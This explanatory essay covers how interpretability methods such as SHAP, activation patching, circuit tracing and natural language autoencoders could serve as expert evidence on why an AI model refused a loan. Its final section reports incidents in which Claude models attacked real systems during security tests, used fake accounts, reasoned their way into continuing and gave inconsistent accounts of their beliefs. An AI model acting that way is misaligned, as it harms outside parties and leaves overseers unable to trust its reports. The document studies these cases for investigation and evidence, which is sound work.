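Occlusion misses redundant causes because when one word is removed, another keeps the score high. If the applicant's name, address and phrasing each suggest Filipino origin, removing them one at a time might barely change the score, and the lender could wrongly present this as proof that origin played no part. KernelSHAP did much better with rare code words, but these are far easier to find than a faint impression of someone's background.

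On ordinary text, the methods agreed less. In an emergency note that Delaunay analysed, occlusion gave the word "emergency" a score of 0.03, LIME gave it 0.10 and KernelSHAP gave it 0.22. The note also said that a relative "insists" on immediate treatment. LIME counted "insists" slightly against an emergency, while KernelSHAP counted it in favour. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trace such disagreements partly to methods that favour particular words or positions in a text, regardless of what the model is doing.

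Other tests have gone worse for SHAP. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, gave GPT and Llama models 14 hidden instructions, such as to oversimplify certain kinds of topic, and tried to recover the rules from the answers. On a score where 1 means that the top-ranked rule is always right, a standard rule-finding method averaged 0.31, and a new one that combined it with SHAP averaged 0.57. Results were poorer for more complicated rules. (Sovrano applied the methods to ratings of each topic, not to individual words, so the loan expert can't simply borrow these figures.)

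*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP values of 116 features inside a model with the effects of changing those features. The size of a SHAP value correlated with the size of the effect at 0.256. Its sign had essentially no relation to the direction of the effect. If that holds for input words too, an expert shouldn't testify that a word pushed the model towards refusal merely because its SHAP value is positive.

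Published faithfulness scores also need to be read with care. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) explains that some tests use a method's own scores to decide how much of the text to keep, so a method that scores every word highly can look better just because the model still receives most of the input. An expert could instead test a method on a model trained to respond to a known cause. *XAI-Units* (2025) did this with a small Llama model trained to give a set response whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". The loan expert could similarly train a copy of the lender's model to refuse applications containing some harmless phrase, then check whether the chosen method identifies that phrase.

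### Using attribution to decide what to test

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this and reply that it is a way of generating hypotheses. A 600-word application contains 179,700 pairs of words, and nobody will write a sensible replacement for each. An attribution can pick out perhaps ten phrases worth testing. The expert then edits those phrases in complete applications, alone and together, and measures how the probability of refusal changes. The opinion rests on the edits, and the attribution explains only why the expert chose them. (Replacing activations instead of words is a further check.)

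This reply seems right, but it helps the applicant more than the lender. If the attribution highlights "Manila" and the edits confirm it, its flaws no longer matter much. If it highlights nothing suspicious, the method may have missed the cause. The expert should also disclose every attribution they ran, because ten methods with different baselines will highlight a suspicious phrase in almost any application.

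### Shapley values in court

No reported ruling appears to address Shapley values or feature importance offered to explain why an AI model produced an output. Courts have dealt with Shapley values in music royalty disputes, where they are used to decide how to divide money, which is close to their original purpose. In *Johnson v. Copyright Royalty Board* (D.C. Cir. 2020), streaming companies objected that the Board had set rates by combining parts of different experts' Shapley analyses. The court upheld that part of the decision, stressing that it reviews such technical rate-setting with particular deference, but sent the rates back to the Board for other reasons.

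The ruling is weak support for an expert in the loan case. It did not apply Rule 702, and according to an article published by the Cato Institute, nobody seriously challenged the method's reliability because nearly every party had hired an economist who used or tolerated it. The economists did disagree over whom to count as a separate player. In the article's example, a renovation worth $120 needs a painter, a decorator and a furniture maker, who get $40 each. If it also needs an estate agent, all four get $30 each. The loan expert faces the same problem when deciding whether to count the employment gap as one factor or two.

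Rulings on other software suggest that a judge would ask whether the expert understands the attribution method. In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a patent case, a federal judge in Delaware excluded a damages opinion because the expert did not understand how two data-analysis tools had produced their figures. *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony* (Riper and Shah, 2025) contrasts this with *McReynolds v. Sodexho*, a 2004 discrimination case in which the court accepted a regression from a standard statistics program because the expert understood the method, although someone else had written the code. An expert who runs a SHAP package on its default settings and can't tell the judge what baseline it used would be closer to the expert in *Jackson*.

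## Tracing the internal steps that caused an output

Replacing "Manila" with "Memphis" in the loan application tests whether the word affected the refusal, but not how. The lender could still argue that the word affected the decision for a lawful reason, such as the cost of sending money abroad. To test that argument, an expert has to change the model's internal computation between the input and the output, and the standard method is patching.

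### How patching works

The expert needs two versions of the application, ideally with the same number of tokens so that the positions line up. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe three runs, which in the loan case would go like this:

1. In the clean run, the expert replays the real application and saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the expert feeds in a copy with neutral substitutes for every sign of national origin and everything else unchanged.
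3. In the patched run, the expert feeds in the altered copy again but overwrites some activations, at a chosen layer and token, with those saved from the real application. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The refusal score here is the model's score for "Refuse" minus its score for "Approve". In an invented example, it is 2.0 on the real application, −1.0 on the altered copy and 1.4 after patching. The recovery is

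$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{1.4-(-1.0)}{2.0-(-1.0)}=\frac{2.4}{3.0}=0.8$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect on the score, and 1 means it fully restored the original score. Here, patching a small set of activations was enough to turn a likely approval back into a likely refusal.

The recovery figure depends on whether it is calculated from scores or probabilities. At a temperature of 1, with only two possible tokens, the three scores correspond to refusal probabilities of 88%, 27% and 80%, which give a recovery of 0.87. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the difference in scores, partly because it can reveal components that make the model's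 answer less likely.

### How the same activations can give 0.35

The lender's expert could patch in the opposite direction, copying activations from the altered version into the model's run on the real application. If the score falls from 2.0 to 0.95, the patch has removed 1.05 of the 3.0-point difference between the two versions, a fraction of 0.35.

Both experts can be right. The first patch, called denoising, tests whether the activations are enough to restore the refusal. The second, called noising, tests whether they are necessary for it. In a room with two lamps, switching one on is enough to light the room, but switching it off doesn't make the room dark if the other is still on. The model may likewise carry information about national origin along more than one path.

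Noising is closer to the but-for test because it starts from the real application and removes something from it. At a temperature near zero, the model refuses whenever the score is above 0, so it would still refuse at 0.95. The lender's expert could truthfully say that these activations were not a but-for cause. But the but-for test applies to national origin, not to one layer of a model, and the altered application as a whole scored −1.0, which means approval. The applicant's expert should therefore replace the activations on all the suspected routes at once.

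The source of the replacement also matters. Some researchers use zeros. These take the model outside its normal range, so *reward-lens* (2026) treats them as an option for when no contrasting pair exists. Others use an average over many texts, which removes only what varies among those texts. If most applicants in the pool send money abroad, the average will still contain signs of that.

The altered application also has to isolate the feature being tested. If the expert deletes the whole Manila sentence, the patch restores both an expense and a hint of origin. Replacing "Manila" with "Memphis" keeps the expense but removes the foreign transfer along with the hint of origin. A further comparison with "Toronto" would help show whether the model responds to Filipino origin or to any payment abroad.

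### When a patch creates its own effect

Copying all the activations at a token moves everything that differs between the two versions. To be more selective, an expert can copy only the part that lies along a probe's direction $w$:

$$h'=h+\frac{w\cdot h_{\text{other}}-w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Here $h$ is the activation in the current run and $h_{\text{other}}$ is the activation in the other run. The patched activation has the other run's probe score but is otherwise the same as $h$.

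Such a mixture may never occur when the model runs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and mentions experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. When that happens, a changed output shows how the model can respond to unusual activations, which may differ from how it processed this applicant's case.

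*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute over a subtler problem, dormant pathways. A direction can combine a part that varies with national origin but that later layers ignore with a part that later layers respond to but that normally has nothing to do with origin. A patch along that direction moves both parts, so the output changes even though origin had no influence in the ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen. Wu and colleagues disputed how common it is and replied that an explanation found this way can still be useful for predicting and controlling the model. That is a reasonable defence in engineering, but a court wants to know what happened in the original run. The expert can check for this problem by swapping the whole activation at the same place. If that has much less effect than swapping one direction, the single-direction result is suspect.

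### The circuit that picks a name

Researchers also use patching to search a whole model for the parts that carry out one task. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. The task was to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time.

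The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first replaced each attention head's direct contribution to the answer with its contribution on sentences containing three unrelated names, and kept the heads that affected the answer. They then looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on, until they had a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

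When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's score difference between the two names. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they tested this, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%.

But when Wang and colleagues disabled all the main name-copying heads, the score difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. An expert who removes a component and sees little change therefore can't conclude that the model wasn't using it. They also searched for the removals that would make the circuit and the full model differ most. The differences they found were very large, so their account was incomplete even for this simple task in a very small model.

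### How small choices change a circuit's score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. They replaced whole heads or only the connections between them, with either averages or activations from another sentence, and did so at every token or only at those the circuit left out. The combination they thought best matched the original hypothesis gave a median score well over 100%. Intervening at every token consistently lowered the score.

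Even the order of the arithmetic can change the result. In an invented example with two sentences, the full model's score differences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

The variation between sentences is a bigger problem for a court. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. A circuit that reproduces the lender's average refusal rate could still be wrong about this applicant, so the expert should report the circuit's score on the disputed application.

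Miller and colleagues argue that the method of replacement is part of the question being asked, not that such scores are meaningless. For example, replacement with an average preserves the information GPT-2 uses to predict that a name should come next, so the resulting circuit explains only which name it picks. They also tested three search methods on two tiny models that researchers had built from known programs. Earlier work had found that the methods missed parts of the correct circuits, but it had defined "correct" using a different kind of replacement from the one used in the search. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. An expert who chooses the replacement method before seeing the results, and explains why it fits the legal question, has a good answer to this objection.

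### Several circuits for one behaviour

Many different circuits in the same network can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. The number fell when they trained networks on several tasks at once, but grew with network size. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

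Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should have to show it. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that lets people predict and control a model's behaviour may be good enough. In the loan case, other valid circuits don't undermine an expert who says only that inferred origin raised the refusal score, but a rival account that fits equally well is a serious problem for one who tells the jury that the model first identified the applicant as Filipino, then rated Filipinos as risky and then refused the loan.

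Makou and colleagues offer a partial answer, suggesting that circuits that look different may carry out the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, open models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text, and the researchers varied how common the words were. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but each worked well on the other's words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two different rules.

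Two experts with different circuit diagrams may therefore agree more than they seem to. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures overlap by the share of connections that circuits have in common, but low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Each expert should run the other's circuit on their own test applications, repeat their own search several times, and rely on the connections that keep appearing. They should test only those connections, because Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components could inflate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

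An expert still cannot infer the lender's circuit from a replica, even if the replica behaves the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks that all performed the same task with 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the key information had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

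An attention head can do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of heads may contain nothing that a jury would recognise. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to get more readable parts. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f=\max(0,\,W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

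In a common version, training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises large or numerous entries in $f$. Each entry of $f$ is called a feature. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so one that responds to Manila street names and Filipino surnames might be labelled "Filipino". The label is a human judgement and may be wrong.

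In March 2025, Anthropic researchers used a related tool to trace how a model reached particular answers. Besides attention, each layer has a part that processes every token separately. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate those parts using readable features. Putting it in their place gives a replacement model. In an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (They left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

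To study one prompt, researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model's run into the replacement model and add error terms that make up the difference between the two models. If the features rebuild a value of 2.0 as 1.6, the error term is 0.4. The corrected replacement matches the original model's output exactly, but only because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. An expert who tells a jury that the replacement "perfectly reproduces" the refusal would be describing a match that the method guarantees.

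An attribution graph shows how features, input tokens and error terms contribute to each other and to the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" appeared to activate features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. They then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California ones, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". A loan applicant would want this kind of evidence, in which changing an intermediate step changes the output as predicted.

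Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They treat the graphs as hypotheses to test by intervening in the original model.

Two scores indicate how much a graph relies on error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than to error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit for important steps whose inputs are mostly features. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for the 18-layer model scored 0.61 and 0.80. A newer design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.617 and 0.902, though on different test prompts. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), describes circuits built from sparse features that broke down badly when researchers removed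 the error terms, which nobody had interpreted.

Because the graph copies the model's attention patterns, it doesn't explain how they formed. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced "B" to a feature marking B as the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. This gap could be serious in the loan case, where the choice between "Refuse" and "Approve" may be similar. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) addresses the gap by extending the graphs to explain attention patterns.

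A cross-examiner could also ask how the researchers chose their interventions. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, which is good practice. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. An expert who does the same should report the results for every layer tried. Ameisen and colleagues also found that their replacement model predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but much less well many layers later.

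Other researchers can at least check the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for building graphs on popular open-weight models. Neuronpedia hosts such graphs and presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. If the lender adapted an open model, both experts could start with the same tools, but they would need to test whether a transcoder trained on the original model still fits the lender's version.

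### Google DeepMind's change of approach

Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then reduced that work. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. Linear probes also require less compute. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match the apparent advantages of sparse autoencoders on several probing tasks. These results give the loan expert a good reason to use a probe when the property is known in advance, as national origin is.

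Late that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team announced a broader change. It had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, in favour of problems where researchers can measure whether a method works. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, and cited sparse autoencoders' persistent errors and the difficulty of studying models that reason at length and use tools. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gave an example from Anthropic, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods for stopping a model from recognising safety tests.

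Opposing counsel will probably quote this as an admission that interpretability has failed, which goes too far. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, and says that more ambitious work might succeed with time. One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected that demanding near-term results steers people away from fundamental discoveries. However, the team says that self-repair, the kind of compensation Wang and colleagues saw in backup heads, prevents causal interventions from giving clean information. That criticism also applies to patching, so an expert should be ready to answer it.

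### What an expert may say about the refusal

Suppose the applicant's expert finds three places in the model that carry apparent Filipino origin, and replaces the activations there with those from the Memphis version. The refusal score on the real application falls from 2.0 to −0.7. Replacing activations at 200 randomly chosen sets of places, with changes of the same size, never moves it by more than 0.2. (These numbers are invented too.) The expert could then testify:

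> "On the recorded application, the model used information associated with Filipino origin. When I replaced that information and left the text unchanged, the model's preferred answer changed from refusal to approval. Changes of the same size elsewhere did not have this effect."

That result supports the use claim and, at a temperature near zero, but-for causation. The evidence is stronger if the same result appears with several comparison cities and if editing the text also produces an approval. If the patch and the text edit disagree, the edit is usually better evidence of the overall effect, since the model could really receive the edited application. The patch is evidence of the internal steps that led to the output.

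The expert should not report a recovery of 0.8 as "national origin was 80% of the reason", because the employment gap could have an equally high recovery and both could be but-for causes. The result also does not show how the model treats other applicants, and it supports an account of each step the model took only if the expert intervened on each step.

If the same patch had left the score near 2.0, the lender's expert could say that these activations weren't necessary for the refusal. To say that national origin played no part, the expert would also have to rule out backup routes through which it could still affect the score. The best way to start is to remove every sign of origin from the application itself and run the model again.

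## Reading activations as text, and the 2026 incident investigations

Patching tests a reason the expert already suspects. If the model refused the loan for a reason nobody thought of, the expert won't have prepared an altered application to reveal it. The expert can use a natural language autoencoder (NLA) without such a guess, because it produces a paragraph of ordinary English about any activation it is given. That makes it the easiest of these methods to show a jury and probably also the easiest to misuse.

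### How an NLA learns to describe an activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both of an NLA's language models as copies of the model they want to study. They call the one that describes activations the verbaliser, and the one that rebuilds them from the description alone the reconstructor. Training repeats the same cycle many times:

1. The researchers run the original model on some text and save one activation, $h$.
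2. The verbaliser writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor turns the description into a new list of numbers, $\hat h$.
4. The software compares the two lists, for example by the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. A smaller error earns a higher reward, and training adjusts both models to earn more.

The training uses no correct descriptions, because nobody has any. Researchers hope that a useful description is the best way to earn the reward. If $h$ comes from the loan application, "someone who supports relatives in the Philippines is applying for a loan" should help the reconstructor much more than "a recipe for soup". A sparse autoencoder also compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but researchers have to work out what each feature means, whereas an NLA produces the description itself.

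### Why an accurate rebuild doesn't make the description true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. The reward depends on how accurately the numbers are rebuilt, and a false statement in a description can improve that accuracy.

In an invented example, the activation rebuilt from the verbaliser's first description of the loan application has an error of 2.0. The second description adds that the applicant is a nurse, and the error falls to 1.9. The applicant is actually a bookkeeper, but if many of the training texts about sending money to the Philippines were about nurses, the word "nurse" could still move the rebuilt activation slightly closer to the original. Training would then favour the false description, and an expert who read it to the jury would be presenting a stereotype as a measurement.

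The two models also train together, so both could come to use a word in the same unusual sense. The rebuilt activation is never exact, so every description leaves something out. The lender therefore can't treat a description without the word "Filipino" as proof that the activation carried no information about origin.

Even a completely accurate description supports only the representation claim, and one that mentions the Philippines may just repeat the application.

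### How the researchers tested it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For all three models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. The descriptions also revealed traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that a reader could infer from the context. This result is close to the loan case because national origin is the same kind of trait.

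In another test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with an NLA did better than those with the baseline tools, and could succeed even without the misbehaving model's training data.

The third kind of evidence comes from Anthropic's checks on Opus 4.6 before its release. The NLA descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented that it was being tested without writing this in its output. The researchers tried to confirm this with other methods, including different interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt.

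These are good reasons to use an NLA to find leads. An investigator can read hundreds of descriptions, discard the wrong ones and still reach the right answer about a model. But an expert on the refused loan has one decision to explain and needs to know how often a particular kind of statement in a description is false, which success at auditing doesn't show.

The two sides might be able to measure it themselves, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and ready-made NLAs for popular open models. If the lender adapted one of those models, the experts would first have to check that the NLA reconstructs the adapted model's activations about as well as the original's.

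### The template lens

Anthropic has used NLAs alongside a simpler tool, the template lens or T-lens. To build one for the word "perhaps", researchers collect many passages that contain it, save the activation just before the word in each, and average those activations. They then measure how closely a new activation resembles the average. A close resemblance suggests that the model is in a state that often comes before "perhaps", even if it goes on to write something else.

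The T-lens gives only a score for each word, so it can't produce a made-up account, but its results are also hard to interpret. A high score for "perhaps" could reflect doubt about whether a website is real or whether a command will work.

These tools are still changing. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) revised a related method, the Jacobian lens, because some of the text positions it averaged over were noisy enough to distort the average. Their version also removes spurious words from the output. An expert who uses such a tool should record its version, since a later one may give a different reading of the same activation.

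### What Anthropic investigated in September 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) comes closest so far to forensic use of these tools. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

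In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public index, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the investigators wanted to know whether the model believed this. If it did, it had made a mistake, though perhaps a careless one. If its activations represented the targets as real, its written reasoning was misleading.

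On July 30, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It withdrew that account in September. It now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards calling the internet simulated, and it regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A lawyer who has only a developer's first statement about an incident has reason to treat it cautiously, since Anthropic changed its account within six weeks despite having full access to the model and every reason to get the answer right.

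### The model's own account

Mythos 5's account had two versions, the reasoning it wrote during the incident and its answers to follow-up questions. To get the answers, investigators cut the recorded transcript at some point, inserted a question and ran the model from there, so the answers are new outputs from after the incident.

To test whether the model could recognise evidence of a real system, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79% of the results as such evidence. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly done so only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It had described the results as simulated 72% of the time and did not address the question in the rest. The model could therefore interpret this evidence correctly, but the long run of earlier work apparently pushed it towards a different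 interpretation, which indicates bias rather than lying.

The model's answers to follow-up questions depended on when and how the investigators asked. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, about 15% did. When the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share rose from 13% to 27%.

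Pressing the model made its account less consistent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead in that case, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. When the model had admitted some possibility of harm and the investigators asked this kind of question, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases, and stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%. Anthropic concluded that at least one of two contradictory answers could not be an honest report of the model's beliefs. (Experiments that edited the transcript to make the internet look more real likewise changed what the model wrote much more than what it did.)

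Another model in the assessment, Claude Opus 4.7, shows how easily a questioner can get the desired answer. It had attacked a real company and described it as real. When the investigators asked whether the model had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

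The lender's lawyer could do the same with the loan model. It might answer yes to both "Did the applicant's debts lead to the refusal?" and "Did you hold the applicant's background against them?" An expert who reports such answers should report every wording they tried. The inconsistencies are more informative than any single answer because they show that the model's account is unreliable, though they don't show the true reason for the refusal.

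### What the activations added

Anthropic then looked for signs that Mythos 5's activations did not match its words. The investigators used the T-lens to compare sentences that described the environment as simulated against a matched control. Uncertainty words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored higher than usual at 11.6% of token positions in those sentences, compared with 8.2% in the control, although the model had written nothing hesitant.

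In 1,000 tokens, that would be 116 positions instead of 82. The signal is about 1.4 times as common, but 1.4 is not the likelihood ratio for hidden doubt. Calculating that ratio would require knowing in which sentences the model really had doubts.

In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly referred to a simulation, the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic made sure that the surrounding text neither contained the word "real" nor questioned the simulation, because the NLA's descriptions could have drawn on it. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the description referred to a real payment page that had just loaded.

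The word "real" is ambiguous here because it can also mean that a page works and is not an error message. The activations may also have carried details typical of real websites even if the model drew no conclusion from them. To interpret the 19%, one would want to know how often an NLA produces the same signal when the model is in a simulation and correctly describes it as one. Exercises with no internet access could provide that comparison.

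The investigators also applied the NLA to follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They looked for descriptions of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". They generated five sets of descriptions for each answer and counted a rationalisation signal as stable if it covered at least ten tokens in at least three of the five sets. Of the 2,430 answers, 103 (4%) had a stable signal.

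Anthropic offers a benign explanation. In these answers, the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued its task afterwards. The NLA may therefore have accurately summarised text that had no hidden motive behind it. This explanation is hard to rule out and would account for all 103 answers.

The second incident that Anthropic examined this way involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The investigators asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It indicated that it would not in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or after narrowing its plan. The NLA gave a stable rationalisation signal in 10 of the 210.

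This time the investigators had a comparison group of answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and chose to stop. They found no reliable signal in those answers. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model sometimes made up a justification afterwards.

The comparison is less convincing than it looks. Ten in 210 is a rate of 4.8%, so a small group could easily have no hits by luck. Suppose the group had consisted of only 15 answers, the number left over from the 225. Even if the signal were just as common among them, the chance of finding none would be

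$$\left(1-\frac{10}{210}\right)^{15}\approx 48\%$$

Bringing this below 5% would take 62 answers. The bigger problem is that an answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing, so an NLA that only summarised the text would find nothing either. A better comparison group would be answers that argue for continuing because the environment is simulated, when it really is. If the signal also appeared in about 5% of those, investigators could not use it to infer hidden motives.

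When investigators analysed this model's reasoning during the incident, they found no evidence that it was deliberately holding back doubts, except at one point. After the model had established that its internet access was real, the NLA showed a consistent sign of rationalisation. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the negative findings, since an expert paid by one side might be tempted to mention only the sign of rationalisation.

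### How much weight Anthropic gave its own tools

Anthropic said the internal evidence on Mythos 5 was inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggested that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. But it noted that the T-lens, the NLA and the follow-up questions all pointed the same way.

That agreement is evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement between three independent witnesses. The T-lens and the NLA both read activations from the same model on the same transcript, so anything unusual about those activations could affect both. When both tools indicate similar concepts, Anthropic treats this as meaningful evidence only that the activations encoded those concepts. A model can encode the idea that a website is real while arguing that it isn't, just as a person has to have a claim in mind to deny it.

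In practice, Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers most, even though the dispute was about whether the model's own account was honest, and activations don't depend on what the model reports. The reason is that researchers have the most experience interpreting written reasoning and answers. They know some of the ways a model's answers go wrong, and can reword a question to see whether the answer changes. They have had far less time to learn how NLAs fail.

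The investigators also relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and could not check every classification by hand. They are most confident in comparisons made with the same classifier, because its errors should affect both sides about equally, and more cautious about absolute rates. By that reasoning, the small difference found with the T-lens may be better evidence than the more dramatic 44 out of 234.

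Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can dispute its reading of the written reasoning. But outsiders can't repeat the activation analysis, which is the least certain part, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. METR, an independent evaluator, has an agreement to investigate the incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

### A second incident, examined twice

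In July 2026, Mythos 5 also acted against real people during security tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code accepted into a real developer's project and used fake accounts to apply pressure. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. From the start, the institute avoided firm claims about what the model believed. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted its researchers as unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

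The institute and Anthropic published separate assessments on October 23. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to direct questions, along with replays in a simulated environment. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the developer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four, the model said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would harm someone and was out of scope, but it still continued in every sample even with all 16.

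For some purposes, that is better evidence than anything the activations provided in September, because it shows that the model's answers did not match its actions without requiring anyone to decide what the model believed.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. In the most common kind, Mythos 5 inferred that the developer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such assistants. Every invalid argument favoured carrying on, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes favour stopping. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task.

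They admit that both the reasoning and the answers came from the models under investigation, and that it is unclear how to verify either. The results also depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models often attacked despite answering yes. When asked only whether the developer was real, just three showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

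Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) focuses on the transcript of the most serious run and also reviews eight others. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared and newer models much less aggressive. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the difference, but the UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

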